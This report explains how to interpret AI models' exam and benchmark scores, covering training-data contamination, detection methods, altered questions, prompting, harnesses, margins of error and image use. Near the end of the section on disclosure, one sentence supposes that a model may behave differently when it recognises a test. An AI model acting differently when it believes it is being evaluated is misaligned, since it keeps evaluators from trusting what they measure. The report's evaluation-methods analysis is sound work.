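A rank is even less informative once a model beats every human candidate. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking beat the top applicant in natural sciences at the University of Tokyo by 50 points, but a one-point lead would have given it the same rank. Percentiles can also hide differences between models. On the first German medical exam, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate was more than four times Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Both models did so much better than the average student that they would probably be near the top of any percentile scale, with almost no gap between them.

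## Had the models seen the questions before?

A student who sees an exam paper in advance can get the top mark without knowing the subject. A model can gain in a similar way, because its training data include past papers, answer keys and discussions of both. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data.

Contamination comes in degrees, which is why the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe memorisation as a spectrum in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. The training data may contain an exact copy of a question with its answer, which the model can reproduce. They may also contain the same question with different names or numbers, or in another language, or just hundreds of past papers that test the same facts in the same style. Human candidates practise on past papers too, which is considered fair, but no candidate reads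 as many as a model does. A model will have been trained on something close to almost any exam question, so it can often answer with shallower reasoning than a person would need.

### OpenAI's check for GPT-4

OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams in its 2023 report, but it found some of the questions in the training data anyway. An appendix describes how OpenAI searched for them:

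1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training data, leaving only letters and numbers.
2. Pick three passages of 50 characters at random from each question, or use the whole question if it is shorter than that.
3. Flag the question if any of the three passages appears in the training data.
4. Drop the flagged questions and work out the score again from the rest.

OpenAI then reported the lower of the two scores. The online article *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* adds up the results and finds that the search flagged about 13 percent of 4,123 questions. The share ranged from none of the bar exam questions to all of the essay questions in the two AP English exams.

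Three short passages cover little of a long question. According to the same article, a single bar exam question may contain 1,500 different passages of 50 characters. Suppose that a web page in the training data quotes a little over a fifth of such a question, enough to include 300 of those passages. The chance that all three samples miss the quotation is

(1 − 300/1,500)³ = 0.8³ ≈ 0.51

so the search would overlook about half of such cases. Finding no bar exam questions in the training data is therefore fairly weak evidence that none were there.

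Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the search would also miss a paraphrased question, such as one with the names and numbers changed. They would have preferred a method that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They concede that this method requires deciding how similar is too similar, which has no objective answer.

The search could also raise false alarms, because OpenAI looked for the question or its background text and ignored the answers. A match may show only that the training data contained a passage the exam quotes. AP English Literature prints extracts from published poems and novels, which may be why the search flagged 45 of its 55 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI did not search the much smaller set of data used to train GPT-4 on human judgements, which it thought was unlikely to contain any particular exam question.

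### Flagged and clean questions compared

If GPT-4 had benefited from seeing questions in training, it should have done better on the flagged questions than on the clean ones, but on the LSAT it did much worse on them. The table shows three of the rows OpenAI published. The third row covers a question bank that doctors use to test their own knowledge.

| Exam (multiple choice) | Questions flagged | Score on flagged | Score on clean | Overall score | Published "degradation" |
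|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 39 of 100 | 64.1% | 83.6% | 76.0% | 10.0% |
| AP English Literature | 45 of 55 | 75.6% | 60.0% | 72.7% | −17.5% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 200 of 1,080 | 73.0% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 0.5% |

The last column does not contain what its caption describes. The caption defines degradation as the clean score minus the flagged score, which for the LSAT would be 83.6 − 64.1 = 19.5 points. The published figure of 10.0 percent comes from a different formula:

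degradation = (clean − overall) / overall = (83.6 − 76.0) / 76.0 ≈ 10.0%

The same formula gives the published figures for the other two exams. The name is also confusing, because a positive figure means that GPT-4's score rose when OpenAI removed the flagged questions.

This matters because OpenAI cites the column as evidence that contamination had no substantial effect, saying that the figures are generally small and as often positive as negative. If f is the share of questions flagged, then

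clean − overall = f × (clean − flagged)

so the column will be close to zero whenever the search flags few questions, however large the gap between the two groups. On the AMC 12 mathematics contest, GPT-4 got the one flagged question wrong and 10 of the 24 clean ones right. The gap is almost 42 points, but the published degradation is 4.2 percent. The column does show how far the total depends on the flagged questions. It does not show whether seeing a question helped GPT-4 to answer it.

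Even the correct gap would not settle that, because the flagged questions may have been harder or easier than the others to begin with. The gap adds two things together:

flagged − clean = M + D

Here M is what the model gained from having seen the flagged questions, and D is how much better or worse it would have done on them than on the others anyway. For the LSAT, the sum is −19.5 points. The data are equally consistent with M being zero and the flagged questions being much harder, or with M being 10 points and the flagged questions being harder still. Rescoring the LSAT without the flagged questions raised the model's score from 163 to 169, or from about the 88th percentile to the 97th. *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* notes that no human candidate has sat an LSAT with 39 percent of the questions missing, so the new percentile means very little.

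The small number of questions is also a problem. AP English Literature has only ten clean questions, and two more correct answers among them would have reversed the sign of the gap. The medical question bank is the most informative of the three because it is much larger. Chance could easily produce its two-point gap, so it doesn't suggest that GPT-4 benefited from seeing the questions, although a difference in difficulty could be hiding a small benefit.

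### Problems from before and after the cutoff

Comparing questions by date is a cleaner test. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have included anything published later. The software engineer Horace He tested GPT-4 on easy problems from the programming site Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from different points in 2021 and found that it regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. The difficulty of "easy" problems might drift over several years, but it is unlikely to have jumped within a week, just when the training data ended. They also gave GPT-4 only the title of a problem, and it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared. It had no internet access, so the link must have come from its training data.

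This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised solutions to programming problems. It does not affect the Codeforces rating that OpenAI published, because OpenAI tested the model on recent problems. It also does not show how much memorisation helped on other exams. Narayanan and Kapoor thought OpenAI had probably not avoided contamination on those exams, but they knew of no clean way to sort the questions by date.

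### Looking for traces of memory

Only a developer can search its own training data, so outside researchers have to look for traces of a question in a model's behaviour. They can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. They can also hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to fill it in. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that GPT-4 reproduced the hidden option exactly for 57 percent of the questions in one test on MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects. Some other methods need the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's exact wording, which companies often withhold.

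Nananukul and Kejriwal tried a harder version of the missing-option test in September 2026. They showed models only the answer options of a medical exam question and asked them to reconstruct the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each reconstruction tested the same thing as the original. Their main comparison covered twelve models and 2,576 questions, mostly from American licensing exams and Indian medical entrance exams. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8 percent of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9 percent. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4 percent of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0 percent of the rest.

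Contamination could produce this gap, but so could differences in difficulty between questions. A model may be able to work out a question from four distinctive options, and questions that are easy to reconstruct may also be easy to answer. The LSAT figures have the same ambiguity between memory and difficulty, but here the researchers could test for it because twelve models had answered every question. When they compared different models on the same question, the link between reconstructing it and answering it correctly almost disappeared.

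The researchers also found little sign of memorization in their other checks. A newer model, rather than a person, checked a sample of 120 successful reconstructions and found none with a distinctive detail that the model being tested could only have remembered. The researchers also gave each model the benchmark's name and the first half of each of 180 questions, and asked it to continue the text exactly. Only 10 of 2,160 attempts came close to the original wording.

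Errors in the answer keys also suggest that the models had not simply memorised the answers. All twelve models missed 107 of the 3,076 questions in the full study, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the keys, and it rated the key as wrong, outdated or open to dispute for 65 of the 107. A model that had memorised the published key would have given the keyed answer even where the key was wrong. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers selected these questions on the basis that every model had missed them, and no doctor has confirmed the audit's findings.

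Methods of this kind can also raise false alarms. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) estimated contamination with a quiz in which a model has to pick out the original wording of a question from reworded versions. For Llama 3.3, the estimates were 17.5 to 18 percent for exam papers from 2015 and 13.5 to 18 percent for papers from 2026, even though Meta had released the model before the 2026 exams took place. Either the examiners reused older questions or much of the estimate is noise. The estimates for the other five models given the quiz were not consistently lower for 2026 either.

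### New exams and private questions

The best protection against exact copies is an exam held after a model's training data ends. Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023) provided an early case in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, which tested GPT-4 on the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes, including the 2023 exam, which appeared well after GPT-4's cutoff. Because the exam deducts marks for wrong answers, they had GPT-4 answer each question several times and skip those on which its answers disagreed too much. With this method, GPT-4 scored in the top 10 to 20 percent of candidates on the 2023 exam. The comparison is rough because they left out questions with diagrams, about 40 percent of the total over the years. Still, GPT-4 could evidently solve some hard new problems, even though it had failed on easy new ones at Codeforces.

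The Japanese medical licensing study from early 2026 has a better design because it compares an old exam, from 2019, with a new one, from 2025. Liu and colleagues chose these exams partly to make that comparison. The health ministry released the 2025 questions and answers on 28 April 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. The scores below combine the study's counts for questions with and without images.

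| Model | Training data ended | 2019 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 95.9% | 96.3% |

None of the differences between the two years is statistically significant. The 2025 paper was a little easier for students, which could hide a small drop in the models' performance. Sixty percent of its questions were answered correctly by at least 90 percent of students, compared with 51 percent of the 2019 questions. But with the 2019 mix of easy and hard questions, Gemini would have scored less than two points lower on the 2025 paper than on the 2019 one, and the other models' scores would have differed by even less. With about 400 questions in each paper, the study could have missed a real difference of two or three points, but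 it is very unlikely to have missed a difference of ten.

Claude Opus 4.1 may have seen some of the questions. Candidates sit the exam in February, and the model's training data ended in March, so questions that candidates remembered might have reached the internet before then. The other three models' data ended before the exam took place. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking later outscored every applicant on the University of Tokyo's 2026 papers. This adds evidence from new exams about a later model and written answers, but there was no older paper for comparison.

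Private questions are a second protection against contamination. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a private set of questions from HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning about everyday events. It scored 95.3 percent, compared with 95.6 percent on the public set. The comparison shows little about how much contamination would have raised the score, because OpenAI had kept the public set out of the training data. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a test by Microsoft and OpenAI that used medical licensing questions behind a paywall, which made memorisation less likely. But subscribers can copy such questions, and evaluators reveal private ones to a company whenever they run them on its servers. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore recommend that medical benchmarks keep some questions private and release new ones on a fixed schedule.

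### Altered questions

Researchers can also change an old question so that a memorised answer no longer works. In a question about a drug dose, for example, changing the patient's weight from 70 kilograms to 50 changes the answer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell changed details in a business school exam question in ways that would not have fooled a person, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got it wrong. A reader commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's article that GPT-4 answered the same prompt correctly every time they tried it. Neither trial was large enough to show much about exams in general.

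Reordering the options is a simpler change, and it should lower the score of a model that has memorised the letter of the correct answer. But as Nananukul and Kejriwal note, models tend to pick certain letters more often, so an answer can change with the order even when the question was not in the model's training data.

In medicine, the best-known test replaces the right answer with "None of the other answers". *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this to 100 questions from a benchmark based on the American licensing exam, and a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. All six models did worse on the altered versions. Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6 to 83.8 percent and o3-mini from 95.6 to 79.4 percent. Llama 3.3 had the largest drop, from 80.9 to 42.6 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet,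 Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 points.

The altered questions set a different task, which weakens Bedi and colleagues' argument that a model that reasoned through them would have scored the same because the medicine had not changed. A candidate answering the original question only has to find the best option, but the altered one requires enough confidence to reject every specific option, including some that may be partly defensible. People find this harder too. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) cites a study in which students' average score fell from 61 to 42 percent when "none of the above" was the right answer. That drop of about 20 points is larger than those of the two reasoning models and smaller than those of the other four. The students took a different test, so one cannot subtract their drop from the models', but it suggests that much of the models'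 loss was not due to memorization.

A model may also have learned to avoid such options in general. *None of the Others* (2025) applied the same change to MMLU and to a set of university entrance questions, and some models did worse than random guessing. The paper attributes this to memorisation, but adds that the models had probably learned in training that "none of the others" is seldom the right answer. A model could learn this without having seen any of the questions. As in the medical test, reasoning models' scores fell the least.

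MediPhi, a small medical model in the Polish study, had the opposite tendency to choose "None of the answers is correct" regardless of the question. Lasik and colleagues concluded that this was why it scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals.

Lasik and colleagues' study is the largest of its kind, with about 26,000 questions that they could alter. Besides replacing the correct answer, they turned some questions into lists from which a model had to select all the true statements and no false ones. The score of the best of the 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, fell by 28 points on the English versions of the exams and by 31 points on the Polish ones. Such lists are much harder than ordinary multiple choice. If a model judges each of five statements correctly 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Lasik and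 colleagues conclude that their contamination estimates cannot account for the drops.

Removing the options altogether has a similar effect. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent when the models had to write their own answers. The researchers infer that much of a multiple-choice score reflects skill in using the options. They are probably right, but the drop overstates how much, because some exam questions make no sense without their options, such as one in the study that asks only for "the true statement" about a certain milk tooth.

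A model can sometimes infer the right answer from the options alone, even in an exam it has never seen. *PersianMedQA* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only the four answer options from Persian medical questions. It chose correctly 35.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It did best in medical ethics, at 46.8 percent, where an option that mentions informed consent is more likely to be right than one that proposes withholding information from a patient.

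A test of altered or unusual questions is more convincing when people take it too. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes medical problems designed to mislead anyone who answers from a familiar pattern. Five physicians averaged 66 percent, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 percent, so the difficulty of the questions alone cannot explain the models' disadvantage. But the models date from early 2025 or before, and five physicians are a small comparison group. The two large studies from 2026 did not include Claude or Gemini, whose latest versions were among the leaders on the German medical exams. It is therefore uncertain how well the strongest current models handle altered questions.

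### How much memory can explain

A simple formula shows why memory mattered so much at Codeforces and matters much less for the highest scores today. Suppose that a model has memorised a share m of the questions and always gets those right, and that it answers a share a of the others correctly. If the memorised questions are no harder or easier than the rest, its score is

S = m + (1 − m) × a

On easy Codeforces problems, GPT-4's success without memory was close to zero, so nearly all of its score on old problems came from memorisation. Memorisation seems less likely to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's 99.3 percent on the first German medical exam. If it had memorised half of the questions, it would still have needed to answer 98.6 percent of the rest correctly. If its real ability only matched the average student's 71 percent, it would have to have memorised about 98 percent of the questions. That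 is not impossible, since candidates sat those papers between 2019 and 2024. But the researchers obtained the questions under restricted access, and models have scored about as well on new Japanese papers as on old ones.

When an exam paper is new, exact copies of its questions in the training data can explain very little of a 2026 model's score. They might explain a few points if the examiners reuse old questions or if some questions leak before the model's training cutoff. Contamination remains a serious concern for public benchmarks and for exams with published answer keys, such as the Indian bar exam, especially when two models differ by only a few points.

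The loosest form of contamination, familiarity with similar past questions, is harder to rule out. New exams follow the same syllabus as old ones and use similar cases and wrong options. A model trained on thousands of past questions can therefore benefit from them on an exam it has never seen. A test based on dates will count this as genuine ability, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict the next exam score. The results on altered questions suggest that some of this ability depends on the usual format, but nobody has yet measured how much by giving altered questions to both the strongest models and people.

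## How much does a score depend on how the model is run?

A model's score depends on how the evaluators run it, even on questions it has never seen. Patel and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same mock CFA Level II questions with two prompts. GPT-4 scored 55.7 percent and failed when prompted to answer directly, but scored 69.9 percent and passed when prompted to think step by step.

Elicitation is how evaluators set up a model to perform a task, including the prompt, the time allowed for reasoning, the number of attempts and any tools. A poor setup understates what the model can do, which matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model could ever do a task. A doctor deciding whether to rely on a model's answers has more reason to worry about a setup tuned to the exam, which overstates what a user will get because most users type a question once and read the first answer.

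### How OpenAI ran GPT-4's exams

OpenAI tried to guard against both errors in 2023. Its multiple-choice prompts included worked examples (few-shot prompting). The art history prompt had five, and GPT-4's explanation was limited to 512 tokens.

OpenAI collected most of the multiple-choice exams in pairs. It tried out its methods on one exam, then ran the model once on the other to get the published score. The biology olympiad and the medical question bank had no second exam, so OpenAI used the method that had worked best on AP Biology. It ran two mathematics contests a second time because of a bug that affected response length.

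A second exam paper matters because the best score from many prompts on the same questions can be partly luck. Suppose evaluators try 20 prompts on a 50-question paper, and the model's true accuracy is 90 percent with each. If the errors in each run are independent, there is about a 91 percent chance that at least one prompt will score 96 percent or more. On a new paper, the winning prompt's expected score would still be 90 percent. This objection applies to Bommarito and Katz's best bar exam result for GPT-3.5, which they picked from many combinations of prompts and settings.

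OpenAI took less care with written answers because human marking is slow. It didn't test different prompts, and it had GPT-4 answer each question only once. For formal essays, the prompt included a top-scoring essay from another exam to keep GPT-4 from writing an unnaturally short reply. GPT-4's low grades in AP English are therefore based partly on one attempt at each essay, using settings OpenAI describes as its best guess.

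GPT-4 averaged 73.7 percent on multiple-choice questions before its training on human judgements and 74.0 percent afterwards, but its scores in some subjects changed much more. Its score rose from 58.3 to 71.7 percent in AP chemistry and fell from 90.0 to 76.7 percent in AP microeconomics. The microeconomics paper had only 30 questions, so the drop amounts to four answers, and some of it may be chance. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for written answers, because its way of asking for them probably favoured a model trained to follow instructions.

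### Worked examples, reasoning and votes

A more elaborate setup could raise GPT-4's scores a lot. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested the model on MedQA, 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4 percent with five worked examples and 90.2 percent with a method they called Medprompt, which required no further training.

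Medprompt starts from a bank of practice questions with known answers. GPT-4 writes an explanation and an answer for each, and the program throws out the questions it got wrong. For each exam question, the program finds the five most similar practice questions and puts them in the prompt along with GPT-4's explanations. GPT-4 reasons through the exam question and answers it five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer.

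The worked examples show the model what kind of answer to give, and they added 2.2 points. Reasoning step by step lets the model work out intermediate results before answering, and this added 3.4 points. The majority vote removes some accidental errors, and shuffling the options counters any preference for a particular letter. Together these two added another 2.2 points. These figures are approximate because the techniques overlap, and adding them in a different order would have divided the gains differently.

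The researchers kept 20 percent of each dataset hidden until the end to check whether they had tuned the method to particular questions. GPT-4 averaged 91.3 percent on the hidden questions and 90.6 percent on the others, so they had not. But Medprompt depends on the exam format, because it shuffles the answer options and draws on similar solved cases. A doctor with a real patient has no list of options and rarely has a bank of such cases to hand.

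A year later, a better model made most of this unnecessary. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) gave MedQA to o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and it scored 96.0 percent with a plain prompt. Adding five worked examples to the prompt lowered its score. Taking a majority vote over several answers still helped on every benchmark, but it was expensive. Running all of MedQA cost about $5 with GPT-4o and a few worked examples, and about $500 with five answers per question from o1-preview.

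For the reasoning models of 2025, the wording of the prompt hardly affects scores on multiple-choice exams. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tried three prompts on 1,037 LSAT questions. One contained only the question, one told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow a set method, and one asked for a single letter with no explanation. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent. Asking for a single letter would have left an older model no room to work through the question, but a reasoning model does this before it begins its visible answer. Changing the order of the options also made almost no difference.

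The CFA results show the same change between generations. Step-by-step prompts raised GPT-4's scores on the first two levels by 7.6 and 14.2 points, while GPT-5 gained 0.6 points on Level I and lost 1.7 on Level II. In 2025, however, *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* found that combining step-by-step reasoning with a vote among five answers raised average accuracy across many models from 61.8 to 69.6 percent on Level III multiple-choice questions. That average probably mixes some models that need the help with others that don't.

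### Reasoning effort and search

Turning off a model's reasoning lowers its score more than changing the prompt does. When Ku turned off reasoning in GPT-5, its score on the larger set of law school questions fell from 98.8 to 95.5 percent, as the number of wrong answers rose from about 12 to about 47. Claude Opus 4 fell from 97.9 to 95.4 percent, with nearly all of the loss in logical reasoning rather than reading comprehension.

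More reasoning does not always improve scores. *CaveBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about physical apparatus from images, compared low and high effort on the same 200 questions. At high effort, OpenAI's Sol improved from 59.5 to 74.0 percent, though it did worse on one type of apparatus. Gemini dropped from 15.5 to 8.0 percent. The paper suggests that with extra effort, a model may consider more details of an image but misread them, which adds mistakes to its reasoning.

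Web search changes what an exam tests, because a model that can search needs to remember less and may find the answers themselves if the answer key is online. Nori and colleagues (2024) report that the medical model Med-Gemini scored 91.1 percent on MedQA using search. But its developers had also trained it on medical data, so we can't tell from this score how much search helped.

### One model under two harnesses

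A harness is the software that feeds a model its tasks, manages its context and tools, and collects its answers. The harness should matter little for a multiple-choice question that fits in a single message, but it can greatly affect scores on tasks with many steps, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. This benchmark consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by making moves.

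GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these games at first. OpenAI traced much of the problem to the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

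The organisation behind the benchmark, ARC Prize, soon found an even larger effect than OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in a higher score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, compares two harnesses on a private set of games. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that a model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction, as OpenAI had recommended. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness.

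| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effect of one setting can depend on another. Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points under the Standard harness but less than one point under the Provider Adapter. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

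TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8 percent on the benchmark came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent on that harness, not the 99.9 percent that many people used. The article's title goes too far, though, because Astra's 99.9 percent needed both the harness and a better model. Sol had similar memory settings in OpenAI's own test and reached only 38.3 percent, although on different games.

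Both of Astra's scores are valid. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it runs them all under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter better shows how well Astra can perform for customers who use the memory features OpenAI built for it. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter. Exam scores should be treated the same way when the model uses code but people taking the exam are not allowed calculators.

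### How much of a score is chance

A score on a short exam is also imprecise because the exam contains only a sample of the possible questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a model that scores 90 percent on 50 questions, this gives

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.083

or about 8 points either way. The model's accuracy on all such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 98 percent. With MedQA's 1,273 questions, the margin would be less than 2 points.

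Running the same questions again does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. Patel and colleagues report that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 93.2 percent on the CFA Level II mocks, with a standard deviation of zero across runs. But the mocks had only 176 questions, so the margin of error is still almost 4 points. GPT-5's lead of about two questions on those exams is weak evidence that it is better.

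The perfect score in the title of Ku's paper also owes something to chance. The test in question is the LSAT from April 2025, which has 77 questions. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 correctly with the plainest prompt, but only 76 and 74 with the other two. On the larger set of questions it scored 97.2 percent. If its errors fall at random, a model with that accuracy gets a perfect paper about one time in nine (0.972⁷⁷ ≈ 0.11). Several strong models took the test with three prompts each, so at least one perfect paper was very likely. GPT-5 did better than Kimi on the larger set but missed one question on the official test. (One mistake still earns the top LSAT score of 180.)

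### Getting the same answer twice

A model can give different answers to the same question, so a score also depends on how evaluators treat repeated attempts. Take a question with two options that a model answers correctly 70 percent of the time, and suppose that its attempts are independent. The chance that at least three out of five answers are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

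while the chance that all five are right is only 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. An evaluator could therefore report 70, 84 or 17 percent for the same ability. Voting also makes things worse on questions that the model usually gets wrong. If it is right only 30 percent of the time, a majority of five is right only 16 percent of the time.

Some questions are harder for a model than others, so its attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. In Ku's voting test, GPT-5's first answers were right 97.3 percent of the time. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, all five answers would be right on about 87 percent of the questions. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 92.8 percent of them.

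Ku concludes that the leading models' errors are deterministic, so taking more samples cannot correct them. GPT-5's results on the larger set do not fit this conclusion well. The majority vote corrected GPT-5's answers to 18 of the 28 questions it had missed on its first attempt, and its score rose to 99.0 percent. Some of that gain may reflect an unlucky first attempt, since GPT-5 had scored 98.8 percent in a separate single run.

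Older models were much less consistent on hard questions. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o each question in GPQA Diamond, a difficult science benchmark, 100 times. When only questions it got right every time counted, it did no better than random guessing. That comparison is harsh, because a guesser with four options is right a quarter of the time on one attempt but almost never 100 times in a row. Still, the model's answers were inconsistent even though the researchers had set its randomness to zero.

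Meincke and colleagues also found that replacing "please" with "I order you" raised or lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on some individual questions by up to 60 points. These changes cancelled out over the whole benchmark, so the average score did not show them.

The right measure depends on how people will use the model. Accuracy on a single attempt is the best guide for someone who asks once, while someone who can ask several times and take the most common answer should look at majority-vote accuracy. If a program will act on the answers without anyone checking them, the share of questions the model gets right every time matters more.

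### What a report of an exam score should disclose

Readers can judge a score only if they know how the evaluators produced it. A report should give:

- the exact version of the model and the date of the test
- the exam paper, the number of questions and any that the evaluators left out
- the full prompt, including worked examples
- the reasoning effort, the limit on the length of answers and the randomness setting
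- the number of attempts at each question and the rule for choosing among them
- the harness, and any search or other tools
- how many setups the evaluators tried, and whether they chose one before seeing the final questions
- who or what marked the answers
- the margin of error and the variation between runs

Even a full report cannot rule out that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

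OpenAI's appendix on GPT-4 meets much of this standard. It includes sample prompts and lists the three dated versions of the model that OpenAI used for different exams. OpenAI also admitted that, because of mismatches in its code, it extracted the model's chosen letter differently on some exams, which it believed had little effect. But it published no margins of error, even for exams with only 25 or 30 multiple-choice questions.

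## Do models use the images in exam questions?

A model can answer a question about a picture correctly without using the picture. Suppose a medical exam describes a lifelong smoker who has lost weight and is coughing up blood, shows a chest X-ray, and asks for the most likely diagnosis. A candidate who never looked at the X-ray would probably still choose lung cancer. In the January 2025 Spanish exam for entry to specialist medical training, the first 25 questions were linked to images, which according to *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance* "could help or be necessary".

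*MMMU-Pro* (2024) gives two reasons why models that cannot see images sometimes correctly answer exam questions that include them. Some questions hardly depend on their image. Others would require a person to look at the image, but a model can work out the answer from the options and what it already knows.

To test for this, evaluators can run the same questions with and without the images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes the two answers as

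M(x, q) and M(∅, q)

where M is the model, x is the image, q is the question and ∅ means that there is no image. The difference in accuracy between the two runs shows how much the images add to the score. It does not show how well the model sees, because even perfect vision adds nothing when the text already settles the answer.

### GPT-4 with and without vision

In 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4's exam results with and without vision. Of the 34 results, 25 were identical, seven were higher with vision and two were lower. The table shows some of the 34 results.

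| Exam | Without vision | With vision |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate Record Examination, quantitative | 157 of 170 | 163 of 170 |
| Graduate Record Examination, verbal | 165 of 170 | 169 of 170 |
| AMC 12 mathematics contest | 48 of 150 | 60 of 150 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest | 36 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 38 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| AP Art History | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

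The clearest gain was on the quantitative section of the Graduate Record Examination, which includes charts and geometric figures. With vision, GPT-4 rose from 67.5 to 82.5 percent correct by OpenAI's scoring formula, or from about the 62nd to the 80th percentile. Some of this may be chance, because GPT-4 also gained 4 points on the verbal section, which has no pictures. The contest results are even weaker evidence, because at 6 points per correct answer, GPT-4 with vision got one fewer question right on the AMC 10 and two more on the AMC 12.

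GPT-4 got the top grade in art history both with and without vision, and so did GPT-3.5. OpenAI's staff had described the images in the free-response questions in words, so comparing GPT-4 with and without vision tests its use of images only on the multiple-choice questions.

GPT-4 did badly on medical images. *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT* tested it on the 2022 Spanish medical exam, where it correctly answered 86.8 percent of the 182 questions without images. On the 23 questions with images, it got six right in English, about as many as guessing among four options would get, and three in Spanish.

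### Spanish health exams in 2026

Models from late 2025 did much better on the same medical exam. In October 2026, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, reported results for GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on the January 2026 exams for medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They ran twelve configurations, which differed in the model, its reasoning effort or the prompt. For medicine, they gave the models the images by hand. For nursing and pharmacy, they used an automated system that passed on only the text. (The psychology exam had no images.)

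| Exam | Images | Correct on questions with images | Correct on other questions | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Supplied | 89.9% | 96.6% | 0.33 |
| Nursing and pharmacy | Withheld | 71.2% | 95.1% | 0.11 |

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio compares the odds for two groups of questions. For medicine, the accuracies in the table give

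(0.899 / 0.101) / (0.966 / 0.034) ≈ 8.9 / 28.4 ≈ 0.31

The published odds ratio of 0.33 also adjusts for how hard human candidates found each question. The models were right about 93 percent as often on questions with images as on the others, not a third as often. The odds ratio is much lower than 93 percent because, when accuracy is close to 100 percent, even a small drop produces a low odds ratio.

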